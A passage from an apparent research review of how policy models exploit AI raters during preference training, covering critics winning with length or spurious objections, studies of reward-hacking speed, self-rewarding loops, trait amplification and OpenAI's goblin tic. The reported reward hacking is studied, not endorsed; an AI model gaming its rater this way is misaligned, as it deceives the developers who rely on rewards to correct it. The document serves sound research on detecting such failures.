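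Slower training may account for some of this stability. The debate runs used a learning rate four times lower, and only about half of each batch trained the model to solve problems. A further experiment is less open to this objection because it compared two versions of debate. The researchers weakened the rater by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The weakened rater stayed accurate for longer when the policy could answer the critique than when it could not.

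The critic can exploit the rater too. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote much longer critiques and won on almost every problem because the rater preferred length. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues expect critics to exploit the rater by default unless developers impose such restrictions. They also discuss a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues in which debate raised accuracy but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

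Other variations were less successful. A frozen critic did no better than the baseline, which suggests that the critic has to improve along with the policy. Asking the rater to compare two solutions sped up exploitation. A critic rewarded for persuading the rater of the truth, whether the solution was right or wrong, improved only slowly. The difficulty lay in convincing the rater, since a critic trained only to classify solutions learned to do so accurately.

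*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which tested debate without training, reports that a critic helps only if it is better than the rater at telling right answers from wrong ones and the rater checks the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. The second condition may be harder to meet outside mathematics, because raters in other subjects often have no calculation to check.

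### What sets the speed of exploitation

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a known bias to the reward to make it easier to tell when the policy began exploiting it. An ordinary rater scored each answer, and a second rater added a bonus if the answer had a chosen feature, such as particular words or self-praise. In six of eight runs, a Qwen3-4B policy learned to exploit the bonus, starting between steps 68 and 478.

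Exploitation started earlier when the feature was more strongly associated with good answers. For each run, the researchers divided the odds of the feature appearing in a good answer by the odds of it appearing in a bad one, using the first 60 steps. On the instruction-following data, exploitation began at step 478 in the run with a ratio of 0.53, step 301 in the run with 0.86, and step 116 in the run with 1.09. The three runs on medical data showed the same pattern. Six runs is a small sample, but the result is consistent with the experiment in *Alignment Tampering*, where a word spread because the better answers contained it. After exploitation began, the feature spread more slowly if it was hard for the policy to produce, as with a strict output format.

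The difference in ability between policy and rater may also affect how quickly the policy exploits the rater. If a smaller difference speeds up exploitation, developers will need ever stronger raters for stronger policies. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) tested this with 12 pairings of small policies and raters on school maths problems. One planned comparison was between a 0.5-billion-parameter policy with a 3-billion-parameter rater and a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with a 7-billion-parameter rater. The first pairing had the larger difference in ability, so exploitation should have been slower if the hypothesis were right, but it reached the chosen threshold 3.5 times sooner.

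The rater's own accuracy seemed to matter more. Before training, Wang measured how reliably each rater scored correct answers above wrong ones written by the policy. Raters that did better on this measure later tended to accept fewer additional wrong answers, with a rank correlation of −0.69 over the 12 pairings. This result is more encouraging than the static test of Qwen3 raters, perhaps because the answers came from the policy itself and the raters differed more in accuracy. Size alone was a poor predictor. Among raters with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the rise in accepted wrong answers ranged from 37% to 85% of the maximum possible.

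The 12 pairings were too few to separate the effect of the rater's accuracy from the effect of the difference in ability between rater and policy. Only one rater was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well as the policy did, so the experiment provides little evidence about policies that are clearly more capable than their raters. A control run with true answers improved the larger policy's accuracy by 5.4 percentage points but didn't detectably improve the smaller one's, so the AI raters may not have caused the smaller policy's lack of progress. A test of other predictors on three new raters was inconclusive.

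### Predicting which error a policy will exploit first

A rater may have many weaknesses, and a policy can learn to exploit one only if it sometimes writes an answer that triggers it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the two requirements in a quantity they call exposure:

$$\text{exposure}=N\times \hat p\times \mathrm{FPR}$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers per training step, $\hat p$ is the share of the starting policy's answers that show a given pattern, and FPR is the false-positive rate, the share of those answers that the rater wrongly accepts. With 256 answers per step, a pattern that appears in 2% of answers and is wrongly accepted 60% of the time is rewarded about 3.1 times per step. One that appears in 1% and is wrongly accepted 90% of the time is rewarded about 2.3 times. The first pattern should therefore become dominant, even though the rater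 wrongly accepts the second at a higher rate.

To test this, the researchers fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter policy to produce 14 known patterns at different rates, then trained it against seven raters that compared its final answers to maths problems with the correct answers. In all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. The false-positive rate alone correctly predicted the first pattern exploited in 6 of the 12 runs, and the policy's tendency to produce the pattern did so in 2. The number of steps before exploitation began was roughly inversely proportional to exposure. In six further runs with only two patterns each, predictions recorded before training correctly identified which pattern would be exploited first and the range of steps in which exploitation would begin.

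Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. This follows from the GRPO formula, which gives an accepted answer a larger advantage when the rater accepts fewer answers. On hard problems, the vulnerable raters initially accepted about 20% of answers, so an accepted answer had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easy problems they accepted more than 60%, and the advantage was 0.7 to 0.8. Moving a policy to harder problems may therefore lead it to start exploiting a rater that had seemed safe.

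Exposure predicts only which pattern the policy exploits first, because training changes how often the policy produces the others. In some runs, the policy later switched to a pattern that the rater accepted more readily. The prediction also covers only patterns that the researchers have listed and that appear in a sample. Before the special fine-tuning, the policy had produced any of the 14 patterns in 19 of about 175,000 answers, and three control runs without that fine-tuning showed no exploitation in 300 steps. With a longer run or wider exploration, a policy could still find an error too rare for such an audit to measure.

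## Experiments that repeat labelling and training over several rounds

*Self-Rewarding Language Models*, a paper from Meta and New York University, made self-rewarding widely known in early 2024. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to rate an answer. A version of the model wrote the example ratings, and the researchers kept those that agreed with human rankings.

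In each round, a separate fixed model wrote new prompts. The model in training wrote four answers to each prompt and scored them from 0 to 5 against a short rubric. Each answer's final score was the average of three ratings. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers became a training pair. After DPO on these pairs, the updated model wrote and rated the answers for the next round. The proof by Fu and colleagues doesn't cover explicit judgements like these ratings.

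The researchers ran only two such rounds. They measured progress on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 prompts on which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The win rate rose from 9.9% to 15.4% and then to 20.4%, while the average answer grew from 1,092 to 1,552 and then to 2,552 characters. The win rate did not correct for length, so part of the gain may come from GPT-4's preference for longer answers. The researchers also preferred the later models in a blind comparison on 50 prompts, but length could have influenced them too.

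The model's ratings improved slightly over the two rounds. When comparing pairs of answers, it agreed with human rankings 78.7% of the time before the first round, 80.4% after it and 81.7% after the second. Training on examples of rating had already raised this figure from 65.1% to 78.7%, so most of the improvement came from human rankings. The test also did not measure how well the model rated its own answers, which were much longer.

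The researchers also used Claude 2, another company's model, to compare saved versions of their model and decide when to stop training, so Claude 2 influenced which version started the next round. Because gains in mathematics and reasoning were small, *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) had the model rate individual steps of a solution.

### Training the rater as well

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) added a step meant to improve the model's ratings. In each round, Llama 3 8B wrote seven answers to each prompt and rated each answer eleven times. It then compared pairs of its own ratings of the same answer and picked the one it judged more accurate. The researchers used DPO to train the model on its preferences among both answers and ratings.

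To limit length, the researchers treated answers with scores close to the best as equally good and chose the shortest of them. Among answers with scores close to the worst, they rejected the longest. Over four rounds, the average answer grew only from 1,899 to 2,003 characters. Without the rule, the last round's average was 2,212. The rule had to be strict by that round, with the top 40% of the score range treated as equally good. The length-controlled win rate, a version of the AlpacaEval score that statistically adjusts for length, rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. Self-rewarding with the same length rule but without training on ratings reached 35.5%.

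The study also found that the model's own bias as a rater grew. When two ratings of the same answer gave different scores, the model picked the higher one 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. When the scores were equal, it picked the rating shown first 48% of the time in the first round and 88% in the second, even though the researchers showed the ratings in both orders and reweighted the results to offset position bias.

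The ratings became more generous as a result. Successive versions of the model rated answers written by the original, unchanged Llama 3 8B, and the average score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5 in two rounds.

A uniform rise in scores would not affect preference labels, but the scale stops at 5, so as scores crowd towards the top, good and mediocre answers become harder to tell apart. The researchers report that this happened, and they trained the model on ratings in only the first two rounds. The policy's win rate continued to rise in rounds three and four, so the growing bias caused no visible decline within four rounds.

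### Length growth with a frozen rater

Answers can also grow longer from round to round when the rater stays the same. In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter chat model for three rounds of DPO. Each round started from the previous round's model and used labels from the same reward model, Starling-RM-34B. By the third round, the average answer was about 5,600 characters long, compared with 1,376 for the starting model and about 2,000 for GPT-4.

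The benchmark's GPT-4 rater preferred these long answers to GPT-4's answers 57.6% of the time, but the length-controlled figure was 45.5%. On Arena-Hard, a set of harder prompts, the model scored 18.1% after three rounds, while a model trained only on the first batch of pairs scored 22.1%.

The researchers then added a length term to the DPO loss:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta m+\alpha\,(|y_w|-|y_l|)\big)$$

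Here $m$ is the usual DPO margin, which measures how far training has raised the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, and $|y|$ is an answer's length in tokens (words or pieces of words). With $\alpha=0.02$, a chosen answer that is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one adds 2 to the sum, so the pair counts as nearly solved before training starts. The size of the update is proportional to one minus the $\sigma$ term. This pair therefore starts with a weight of 0.12, about a seventh of the 0.88 given to a pair whose chosen answer is 100 tokens shorter.

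With this penalty in the second and third rounds, average length stayed at about 2,000 characters and the length-controlled win rate reached 50.5%. The gain therefore did not require the extra length. But the penalty counters only length. Accuracy on GSM8K maths problems fell from 73.7% after the first round to 65.8% after the third, and the Arena-Hard score of 20.7% was still below that of the model trained on one batch.

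Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *AIPO*, saw the same growth even though they generated new prompts for every round. They also found that, in a single round with the same prompts and reward model, training on the policy's own answers gave an average length of 2,198 characters, compared with 1,623 when training on other models' answers.

### A fall in the third round

*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) ran self-labelling loops long enough to see results decline. It started with two models already trained with DPO and compared two ways for a model to rate its own answers. One was a prompt asking for a score from 0 to 5, as in self-rewarding. The other was the implicit reward, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, which is the score a DPO-trained model implies for each answer. The paper's own method, DICE, used the implicit reward with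 a length penalty and mixed in some of the original preference data. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Model and rating method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, prompted scores | 18.2% | 20.3% | 21.8% | 16.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, DICE | 18.2% | 25.1% | 27.6% | 20.6% |
| Zephyr 7B, prompted scores | 12.7% | 15.4% | 14.1% | 14.0% |
| Zephyr 7B, DICE | 12.7% | 19.0% | 20.7% | 14.0% |

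A preference for length in the labels is an unlikely cause. On Zephyr, the uncorrected implicit reward chose answers that were on average 1,031 characters longer than those it rejected, but the researchers set DICE's penalty so that chosen and rejected answers had about the same average length. For the prompted scores, the best penalty was zero, so those labels had no overall preference for length to correct. The ordinary win rates also fell in the third round.

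The training settings may have contributed. The researchers tuned the penalty weight $\beta$ in the first round and kept it for the later ones.

A comparison run without self-rating showed an even steeper fall. When the researchers trained Zephyr on the original preference pairs for a second round, its win rate dropped from 13.4% to 5.0%. The labels were the same in both rounds, so a change in the rater can't explain the drop. The researchers suggest overfitting and stale data as causes. Llama 3 8B's score instead rose from 20.2% to 21.0%.

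### Planting a trait and following it

Win rates combine many changes in a model's answers. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, instead planted a known trait in a model and followed it over repeated rounds. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.) They used seven traits:

- a mystical, effusive tone, which they call bliss
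- superstitious optimism, which they call lucky
- sycophancy
- hopelessness
- misanthropy
- misalignment, planted with examples of risky financial advice
- pessimism about Nvidia's shares

GPT-4o-mini scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100 in answers to 12 prompts. If $s(M)$ is a model's average score, $M_{\text{seed}}$ the model with the planted trait and $M_j$ the model after round $j$, a run counts as amplification when

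$$\max_{j\ge 4}\big[s(M_j)-s(M_{\text{seed}})\big]\ge 15$$

The trait must therefore be at least 15 points stronger than in the seeded model in at least one round from the fourth onward.

In the simplest kind of training, each round fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model to imitate the previous model's chat answers. Traits mostly faded or stayed level. With enough data, the bliss trait persisted for 20 rounds without growing. Increases were rare and hard to reproduce. The lucky trait grew when the researchers planted it with 24 examples, but with 26 it had almost vanished by the sixth round. When they reran cases of amplification with new random seeds, 43 of 170 runs amplified the trait again. When they also retrained the model in which they had planted the trait, only 1 of 170 did. Models often became less coherent as a trait grew, and some "lucky" models ended up writing little except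 emojis.

The second kind of training used free-form documents instead of chat answers, to imitate how AI text on the web enters later models' training data. The researchers tested bliss, misalignment and pessimism about Nvidia on four models. Only 12 of 270 trials met the definition of amplification.

The third kind was DPO, tested on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with four of the traits. The chosen answer always came from the latest model and the rejected one from the original model. When each round continued from the last model, the bliss and lucky traits grew strongly across a wide range of settings, misanthropy grew moderately, and misalignment hardly grew at all. The answers stayed fairly coherent in most of these runs, though sentences could become very short. When each round restarted from the original model, the growth mostly disappeared, except with a constant learning rate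 and a large dataset, where the trait stopped growing after the second round.

Continuing from the last model isn't enough to cause amplification, since the researchers also did this with document training and found none. In the DPO runs, every round also pushed the model away from its original answers and towards its newest ones.

That push came from a fixed rule, and no rater read the answers. The rule labels the newest model's answer as preferred even when it is extreme or barely coherent. A real rater might mark such answers down and stop the trait from growing, or might be indifferent to the trait and never start its growth. The experiment shows what steady pressure in one direction does to a policy, but not how often AI raters apply such pressure. Its pairs also contain answers from two different models, whereas most self-labelling loops compare answers from the same model. The trait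 still grew when the rejected answers came from the model two rounds earlier, so its growth does not depend on a comparison with the original model.

The success of restarting is more surprising than it looks. The rule's labels are the same as those of a Bradley-Terry rater whose score is $\log(\pi_{t-1}/\pi_0)$, where $\pi_{t-1}$ is the previous round's model and $\pi_0$ the original. The exact DPO solution for a restarted round is then

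$$\pi_t\;\propto\;\pi_0\left(\frac{\pi_{t-1}}{\pi_0}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose the previous model has raised the odds of a trait to 1.5 times their original level. Even at $\beta=0.4$, the strongest penalty Roe and colleagues used, the exact solution raises them to about 2.8 times the original level. Restarted training should therefore amplify the trait too. It didn't, probably because most runs used no more than 160 pairs per round and trained on each pair once, so every round ended far from the exact solution. Restarting limits how much a policy can change when the rounds are short, but a developer who trains for much longer in each round may lose that protection.

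### Repairing examples instead of training on comparisons

In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) asked whether developers should use an unreliable rater's comparisons differently. In most of their experiments, a small model supervised a larger one, for example with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters respectively. The small model wrote the example answers for the initial fine-tuning, and a classifier built from that model then compared answers.

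One arm used the comparisons for repeated rounds of DPO, each continuing from the last model. The other used them to repair the example answers, in a procedure called iterative label refinement:

1. Split the examples in half and fine-tune a separate model on each half.
2. Have each model answer the prompts in the half it did not train on.
3. Ask the rater to compare each new answer with the existing example.
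4. Replace the example if the rater prefers the new answer, up to 15% of the dataset per round.
5. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the base model on the repaired dataset.

Refinement beat DPO in all four settings, which covered school maths, database code and safe instruction-following. DPO improved little or not at all on the initial fine-tuning and sometimes made the model worse. On maths, the researchers also replaced the weak rater with one that checked answers against the known solutions. DPO then worked, so its failure came largely from the weak rater's bad comparisons. With the weak rater, a small penalty let the model exploit the rater's errors, while a large one stopped it from unlearning mistakes it had picked up from the original examples.

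Performance fell when the researchers replaced examples without asking the rater, so refinement still needed the comparisons. They argue that the dataset improves as long as the rater picks the better answer more than half the time, but this depends on the quality of the new answers. Among pairs in which exactly one answer is correct, if the existing example is correct in a share $a$ of them and the rater is right with probability $q$, replacement gains $(1-a)\,q$ correct answers per pair and loses $a\,(1-q)$. The dataset therefore improves only if $q>a$. A rater that is right 55% of the time helps when the old and new answers are equally good, but makes the dataset worse once the existing examples are correct in 60% of these pairs. Refinement may therefore need a better rater as the dataset improves.

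In a smaller experiment, people working under time pressure had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 example answers and up to a minute for each comparison. Refinement improved the model in both rounds, while the gains from DPO with a weak penalty came quickly and then levelled off. The results resembled those from the simulations with poor examples and good comparisons, so comparing the answers may have been easy even for people in a hurry.

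The two arms differ in how they train as well as in how they use the comparisons. Refinement restarts from the base model every round and trains by imitation, while DPO continues from the previous round's model. Roe and colleagues' results suggest that restarting could account for part of the advantage, but Ye and colleagues did not test restarted DPO.

### Three explanations for late decline

Results might get worse in later rounds because the rater's bias grows, because the candidate answers become too similar to rank, or because the model sees the same prompts repeatedly.

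*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* has the best evidence that a rater's bias can grow, because it tested successive raters on answers from the same unchanged model. But its policy didn't decline. In the length experiment by Liu and colleagues, the rater was frozen, so the growth was in the policy's answers. Comparing the runs with and without the penalty isolates the harm from length, which was about 5 percentage points of length-controlled win rate. Ye and colleagues isolated the effect of comparison quality by changing only the rater, though their test covers all of a rater's errors, not just its systematic biases.

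The evidence for vanishing differences is less direct. Shen and colleagues measured how similar the chosen and rejected answers were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical. The average was 0.86 for pairs written by the policy and 0.64 for pairs written by other models. This shows that a model's own answers are hard to rank, but because they measured it only once, it doesn't show that the answers become more alike over the rounds. Ties were also common in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, partly because its five-point scale was too coarse to capture small differences.

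Smaller differences between answers would also give an existing bias more influence. In the earlier example, the rater overrates some feature by 0.41. A better answer that lacks the feature but leads by 1 point in quality still wins 64% of the time. If its lead shrinks to 0.2, it wins only 45% of the time, so the labels favour the worse answer. The rater's bias is the same in both cases, so a decline that looks like growing bias could come entirely from the answers becoming more alike.

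Chen and colleagues suggest that reusing prompts may have caused the third-round fall. They used the same prompts in every round, whereas the self-rewarding and meta-rewarding models were trained on new prompts each round and were still improving when the experiments ended. These studies differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show that reuse was the cause. Ye and colleagues' results are evidence that reuse alone is not enough to cause a fall, because their DPO runs also reused prompts and, when the comparisons were accurate, still produced a better model than the initial one after four rounds. None of these studies tested the suggestion directly by running the same loop with repeated prompts and with new ones.

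## What has been seen in released datasets and deployed models

In the experiments so far, researchers chose the feature, the rater or the training schedule. Evidence from commercial products is much scarcer, because tracing a behavior back to a reward requires access to the developer's training data. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is a rare account from a company with this access. It explains why the models behind ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, kept mentioning goblins.

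### How the goblins multiplied

In November 2025, users complained that the newly released GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked for both words to be included. Mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and mentions of "gremlin" by 52%, but nobody found this especially alarming at the time.

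A few months later, GPT-5.4 brought a bigger increase, and a second analysis found the words concentrated in responses that used "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Nerdy added a system prompt (text that precedes the user's message) describing a playful, wise mentor who undercuts pretension with humorous language. It accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, a rate per response about 78 times that in the rest of ChatGPT.

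A prompt like this would lead to some mentions of goblins even if nothing had gone wrong in training. But the words were becoming more common from release to release, so OpenAI suspected the training too. It used Codex to compare answers that the model had written during reinforcement learning, setting those that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" against answers to the same task that didn't. The task had to be the same because a request for a fantasy story makes goblins more likely whatever the reward. The reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring the answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

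OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets there were or how much higher the scores were. A figure of 76.2% requires at least 21 datasets, with answers mentioning creatures scoring higher in 16 of them. Even with only 21, a result that lopsided would occur only about 1% of the time if creatures had no effect on the reward, assuming the datasets are independent. So the reward probably did favour these answers.

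It's less clear why. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too, and OpenAI wanted to reward playfulness. The word could have spread just by appearing in good answers, as "AI" did in *Alignment Tampering*. OpenAI writes that it unknowingly gave high rewards for creature metaphors in particular, but it also describes a loop that starts with rewards for a playful style, where some of the rewarded examples happen to contain the tic. OpenAI doesn't report replacing only the goblin in each answer and scoring it again, which would help to separate the two explanations.

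### From one personality to all of them

OpenAI applied the reward only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt, but the company found that mentions grew during training by nearly the same proportion in answers written without it.

The same proportional growth can mean very different absolute increases. For example, a word's frequency could double from 8% to 16% of answers under the prompt, but only from 0.1% to 0.2% elsewhere. Near-equal proportional growth still suggests that training boosted the word about as strongly without the prompt as with it, because in the exact solution given earlier, a bonus for a feature multiplies the feature's odds, which for a rare word is almost the same as multiplying its frequency.

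OpenAI also describes a second route, in which developers reuse some of a model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning. If the rewarded answers mention goblins, the next model learns to imitate them and mentions goblins more often. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". Further investigation identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics too, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. This is a form of error compounding in which the answers themselves carry the error, without any new labels. OpenAI says preference data could also carry these tics but doesn't report finding them there.

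Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested how far a habit of mentioning goblins spreads from one system prompt to others. They fine-tuned small open models, each with a single system prompt, on answers that always mentioned a goblin, and then counted goblin mentions under other prompts. Llama-3.1-8B, trained with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", mentioned goblins in 60.1% of its answers under that prompt and 50.5% under the others. But when the researchers trained a model with the first sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the habit mostly did not spread, and the rate of goblin mentions was 61.9 percentage points higher under that sentence than under other prompts.

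They attribute the difference to how close a prompt keeps the model to its default persona, which is how it behaves without a system prompt. They measured this by comparing the model's internal activations with and without each prompt. Across 15 training prompts and four habits, greater distance correlated with narrower spread, at an average of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama.

On this evidence, a habit learned under the Nerdy prompt should have appeared mostly under that prompt. The conflict with OpenAI's observation may arise because Zhao and colleagues taught the habit by imitation rather than reward, and in far smaller models. Training history may also explain it. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues first taught the habit with no system prompt, then continued training under a more specific one. The table shows how often the model mentioned goblins under other prompts, averaged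 over three choices of the specific prompt.

| Goblin training | Mentions under other prompts |
|---|---|
| Specific prompt only | 0.4% |
| No system prompt only | 46.4% |
| No system prompt, then specific prompt | 68.0% |

Training under the specific prompt therefore added about 22 points elsewhere when the model already had the habit, and almost nothing when it didn't. If the same holds for large models, OpenAI's two routes would have reinforced each other. Goblins in the general fine-tuning data would have made it easier for the Nerdy reward to affect every other personality.

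### The repairs, and why GPT-5.5 missed them

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking's live traffic fell. The company also removed the reward signal from training and filtered out training data containing creature words. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. Although GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had.

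OpenAI employees noticed GPT-5.5's habit of mentioning goblins and other creatures as soon as they began testing it in Codex. OpenAI responded by instructing the model not to mention goblins, pigeons or any other creature unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reprints the instruction, which hides the habit in Codex without changing the model. OpenAI also published a command for users who want to remove the instruction.

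Filtering by word was possible because a short list of words was enough to identify this habit. The filter would not catch other forms of forced whimsy, so removing the reward was probably the more important fix. OpenAI gives no figures for a model trained after both fixes.

Zhao and colleagues tried to confine a quirk to one system prompt instead of removing it. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on goblin answers under the helpful-assistant prompt, with a KL penalty for changing the model's behaviour when there was no system prompt. Goblin mentions under other prompts fell from 39.4% to 4.5%, while the rate under the training prompt rose from 56.0% to 61.0%. A developer could use this method to keep a quirk within one personality, but only if the model doesn't also learn it from the general training data.

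### What OpenAI doesn't say

The largest gap is that OpenAI doesn't say whether the Nerdy reward came from a prompted language model, a reward model fitted to human or AI comparisons, or something else. Its usual practice doesn't settle the question, because when it explained an earlier sycophancy problem, it said that its reinforcement learning uses reward signals "from a variety of sources" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The goblins are therefore good evidence that a bias in a reward can spread through a deployed model, but weaker evidence about AI raters in particular.

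OpenAI doesn't estimate how much each route contributed, either. Retiring the personality reduced mentions in live traffic, but this only shows how many of them came from people using the Nerdy prompt. To separate the routes, OpenAI would have to train one model with the reward and clean fine-tuning data, and another with the goblin-filled data and no reward. It also doesn't say whether GPT-5.5 continued from an earlier model's weights. In the DPO experiments by Roe and colleagues, that choice largely determined whether traits grew. OpenAI accepts that the habit may have started before GPT-5.1, in which case the Nerdy reward may have amplified an existing habit.

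### Top scores for bad answers in UltraFeedback

Outsiders can check the labels in a public dataset. For *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected 63,967 prompts and had four models from a pool of 17 answer each one. GPT-4 then rated the 255,864 answers in two ways. It scored the four answers to each prompt together, from 1 to 5, on helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. It also critiqued each answer on its own and gave it an overall score.

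The developers of Zephyr 7B, an open chat model, used the overall scores to choose which answers to train towards. Argilla, a data annotation company, later sorted the data by score and read some of the highest-rated answers. Some were plainly bad and had very negative critiques from GPT-4, yet their overall score was 10, the maximum. Argilla found hundreds of such cases, reported the fault to the dataset's makers, and narrowed the problem down to about 2,000 examples.

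If each example is one answer, that is about 0.8% of the answers. The effect on the training pairs could be larger, because a false 10 puts an answer first or tied for first in its group of four. If every case fell under a different prompt, about 3% of prompts would be affected. Error rates of this size did little harm in the earlier experiments with random flips, but these errors were worse than typical flips because they promoted answers that the same rater had severely criticised.

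While the makers' scores were still uncorrected, Argilla built a new version that ranked answers by the average of the four aspect ratings. The chosen answer changed in about half of all cases. This shows how much a preference label can depend on how a developer asks the same rater for a score. The share that changed isn't an error rate, because the two scoring methods could disagree even when neither contained a fault.

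Argilla then trained a model called Notus on the new version, using Zephyr's recipe and changing only the preference data. Notus beat the benchmark's reference answers on AlpacaEval 91.4% of the time, compared with 90.6% for Zephyr, a difference of about seven prompts. On MT-Bench, Notus scored 7.30 and Zephyr scored 7.34. Notus's average over seven academic benchmarks was 0.7 points higher than Zephyr's. The lead is 1.4 points without TruthfulQA, which is unreliable here because UltraFeedback contains some of its prompts.

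Larger tests also favour the aspect ratings slightly. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (*Unpacking DPO and PPO*, 2024) trained a 13-billion-parameter model with DPO on about 61,000 UltraFeedback pairs. Its average benchmark score rose from 56.8 to 60.3 with the overall scores and to 61.0 with the averaged aspect ratings. Cui and colleagues had found a similar gap in reward models, which predicted human choices 71.0% of the time when trained on aspect ratings and 69.9% when trained on overall scores. They suggest that GPT-4 applied a more consistent standard to the aspect ratings because it saw all four answers at once. The false 10s may also have contributed, but none of these comparisons isolates their effect.

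### Disagreement is not an error count

Other researchers have rescored UltraFeedback with newer raters. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) found that a separate reward model preferred the chosen answer in only 70 to 80% of the pairs in UltraFeedback and three other public datasets. *Helpful or Safe?* (2026) reports 73.0% and 74.6% agreement for two general reward models on 500 UltraFeedback pairs.

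Agreement of 74% does not establish that a quarter of the labels are wrong. If the original labels and the new rater are equally accurate and err independently, each is right about 85% of the time. If they share a bias, they can agree more often and both be wrong. People also disagree with each other. When Cui and colleagues had three annotators judge 400 comparisons with ties allowed, a quarter of them from UltraFeedback, any two annotators gave the same verdict only 55 to 58% of the time.

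In *Helpful or Safe?*, a scorer trained to judge safety agreed with 45.2% of the labels, slightly below chance. The paper interprets this as a sign that the labels favor helpfulness over safety. However, safety wasn't one of the four criteria GPT-4 used for labeling, and the dataset's makers didn't deliberately include safety conversations, so many pairs may not differ in safety. Either way, a developer who uses these labels as a general measure of quality will teach the model little about safety.

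### Conspicuous errors and missing comparisons

The goblin case shows that a reward's bias can get through a large company's testing and spread across several releases of a widely used product, but it doesn't show how often this happens. "Goblin" is rare enough in ordinary answers for users to notice when it appears more often, and a perfect score next to a scathing critique is easy to recognise once someone looks. A reward that made answers slightly longer or more agreeable would produce no unusual word to search for. The published cases are therefore a sample of conspicuous errors, from developers and datasets that someone chose to investigate.

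It's also hard to tell what would have happened without the fault. UltraFeedback allows a partial comparison, because Argilla trained a second model with the same recipe and different labels. There is no public counterpart of GPT-5.5 trained without both the Nerdy reward and its traces in the training data. The 175% rise after GPT-5.1 can't be taken as the size of the reward's effect either, because the model, its training and its users' requests may all have changed between the two periods.

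## Tests of agreement checks and confidence filters

OpenAI could filter its training data for goblins because it knew which words to look for, but an agreement check doesn't require that knowledge. The developer gets a second verdict on the same pair of answers and discards the label, or gives it less weight, if the two verdicts differ. Random errors seldom repeat, so the check removes most of them. It removes a systematic bias only if the second verdict doesn't share it, and many checks get that verdict from the same model or a very similar one.

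### Asking the same rater again

The simplest check is to swap the order of the answers. Let $\Delta$ be the rater's score for answer A minus its score for answer B, and suppose the rater adds a bonus $c$ to whichever answer comes first. The gap is then $\Delta+c$ when A comes first and $\Delta-c$ when B does. If the rater always picks the higher total, the two verdicts match exactly when $|\Delta|>c$. A developer who drops the mismatches therefore drops every pair whose original scores differ by less than $c$. Averaging the two probabilities instead, as in the earlier tests, keeps every pair.

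Neither version corrects $\Delta$. If the rater overrates long answers by 0.5 and its position bonus is 0.3, the longer of two equally good answers wins in both orders, so the label passes the check. Qian's essay experiment used this filter, and the labels it kept still mostly favoured the shorter essay.

A developer can also ask the same question several times and keep a pair only if the verdict never changes. This catches verdicts that depend on chance, but it exaggerates weak preferences. Suppose the rater picks the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time on each try. When three tries agree, they favour the longer answer with probability $0.6^3/(0.6^3+0.4^3)$, or 77%.

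Some raters change their verdicts too rarely for repeated runs to reveal much. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had AI raters mark texts against written criteria. Two runs of GPT-5.6 Luna gave the same verdict on 71 of 82 items. Perplexity's Decider, a typed decision model, never changed a verdict when the researchers resubmitted about a tenth of the texts. Yet its main set of verdicts matched the human labels only 41 to 80% of the time, depending on the dataset.

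### Requiring several raters to agree

A different rater may make different mistakes. If two raters are right with probabilities $a$ and $b$ and their errors are independent, the labels on which they agree are right with probability

$$\frac{ab}{ab+(1-a)(1-b)}$$

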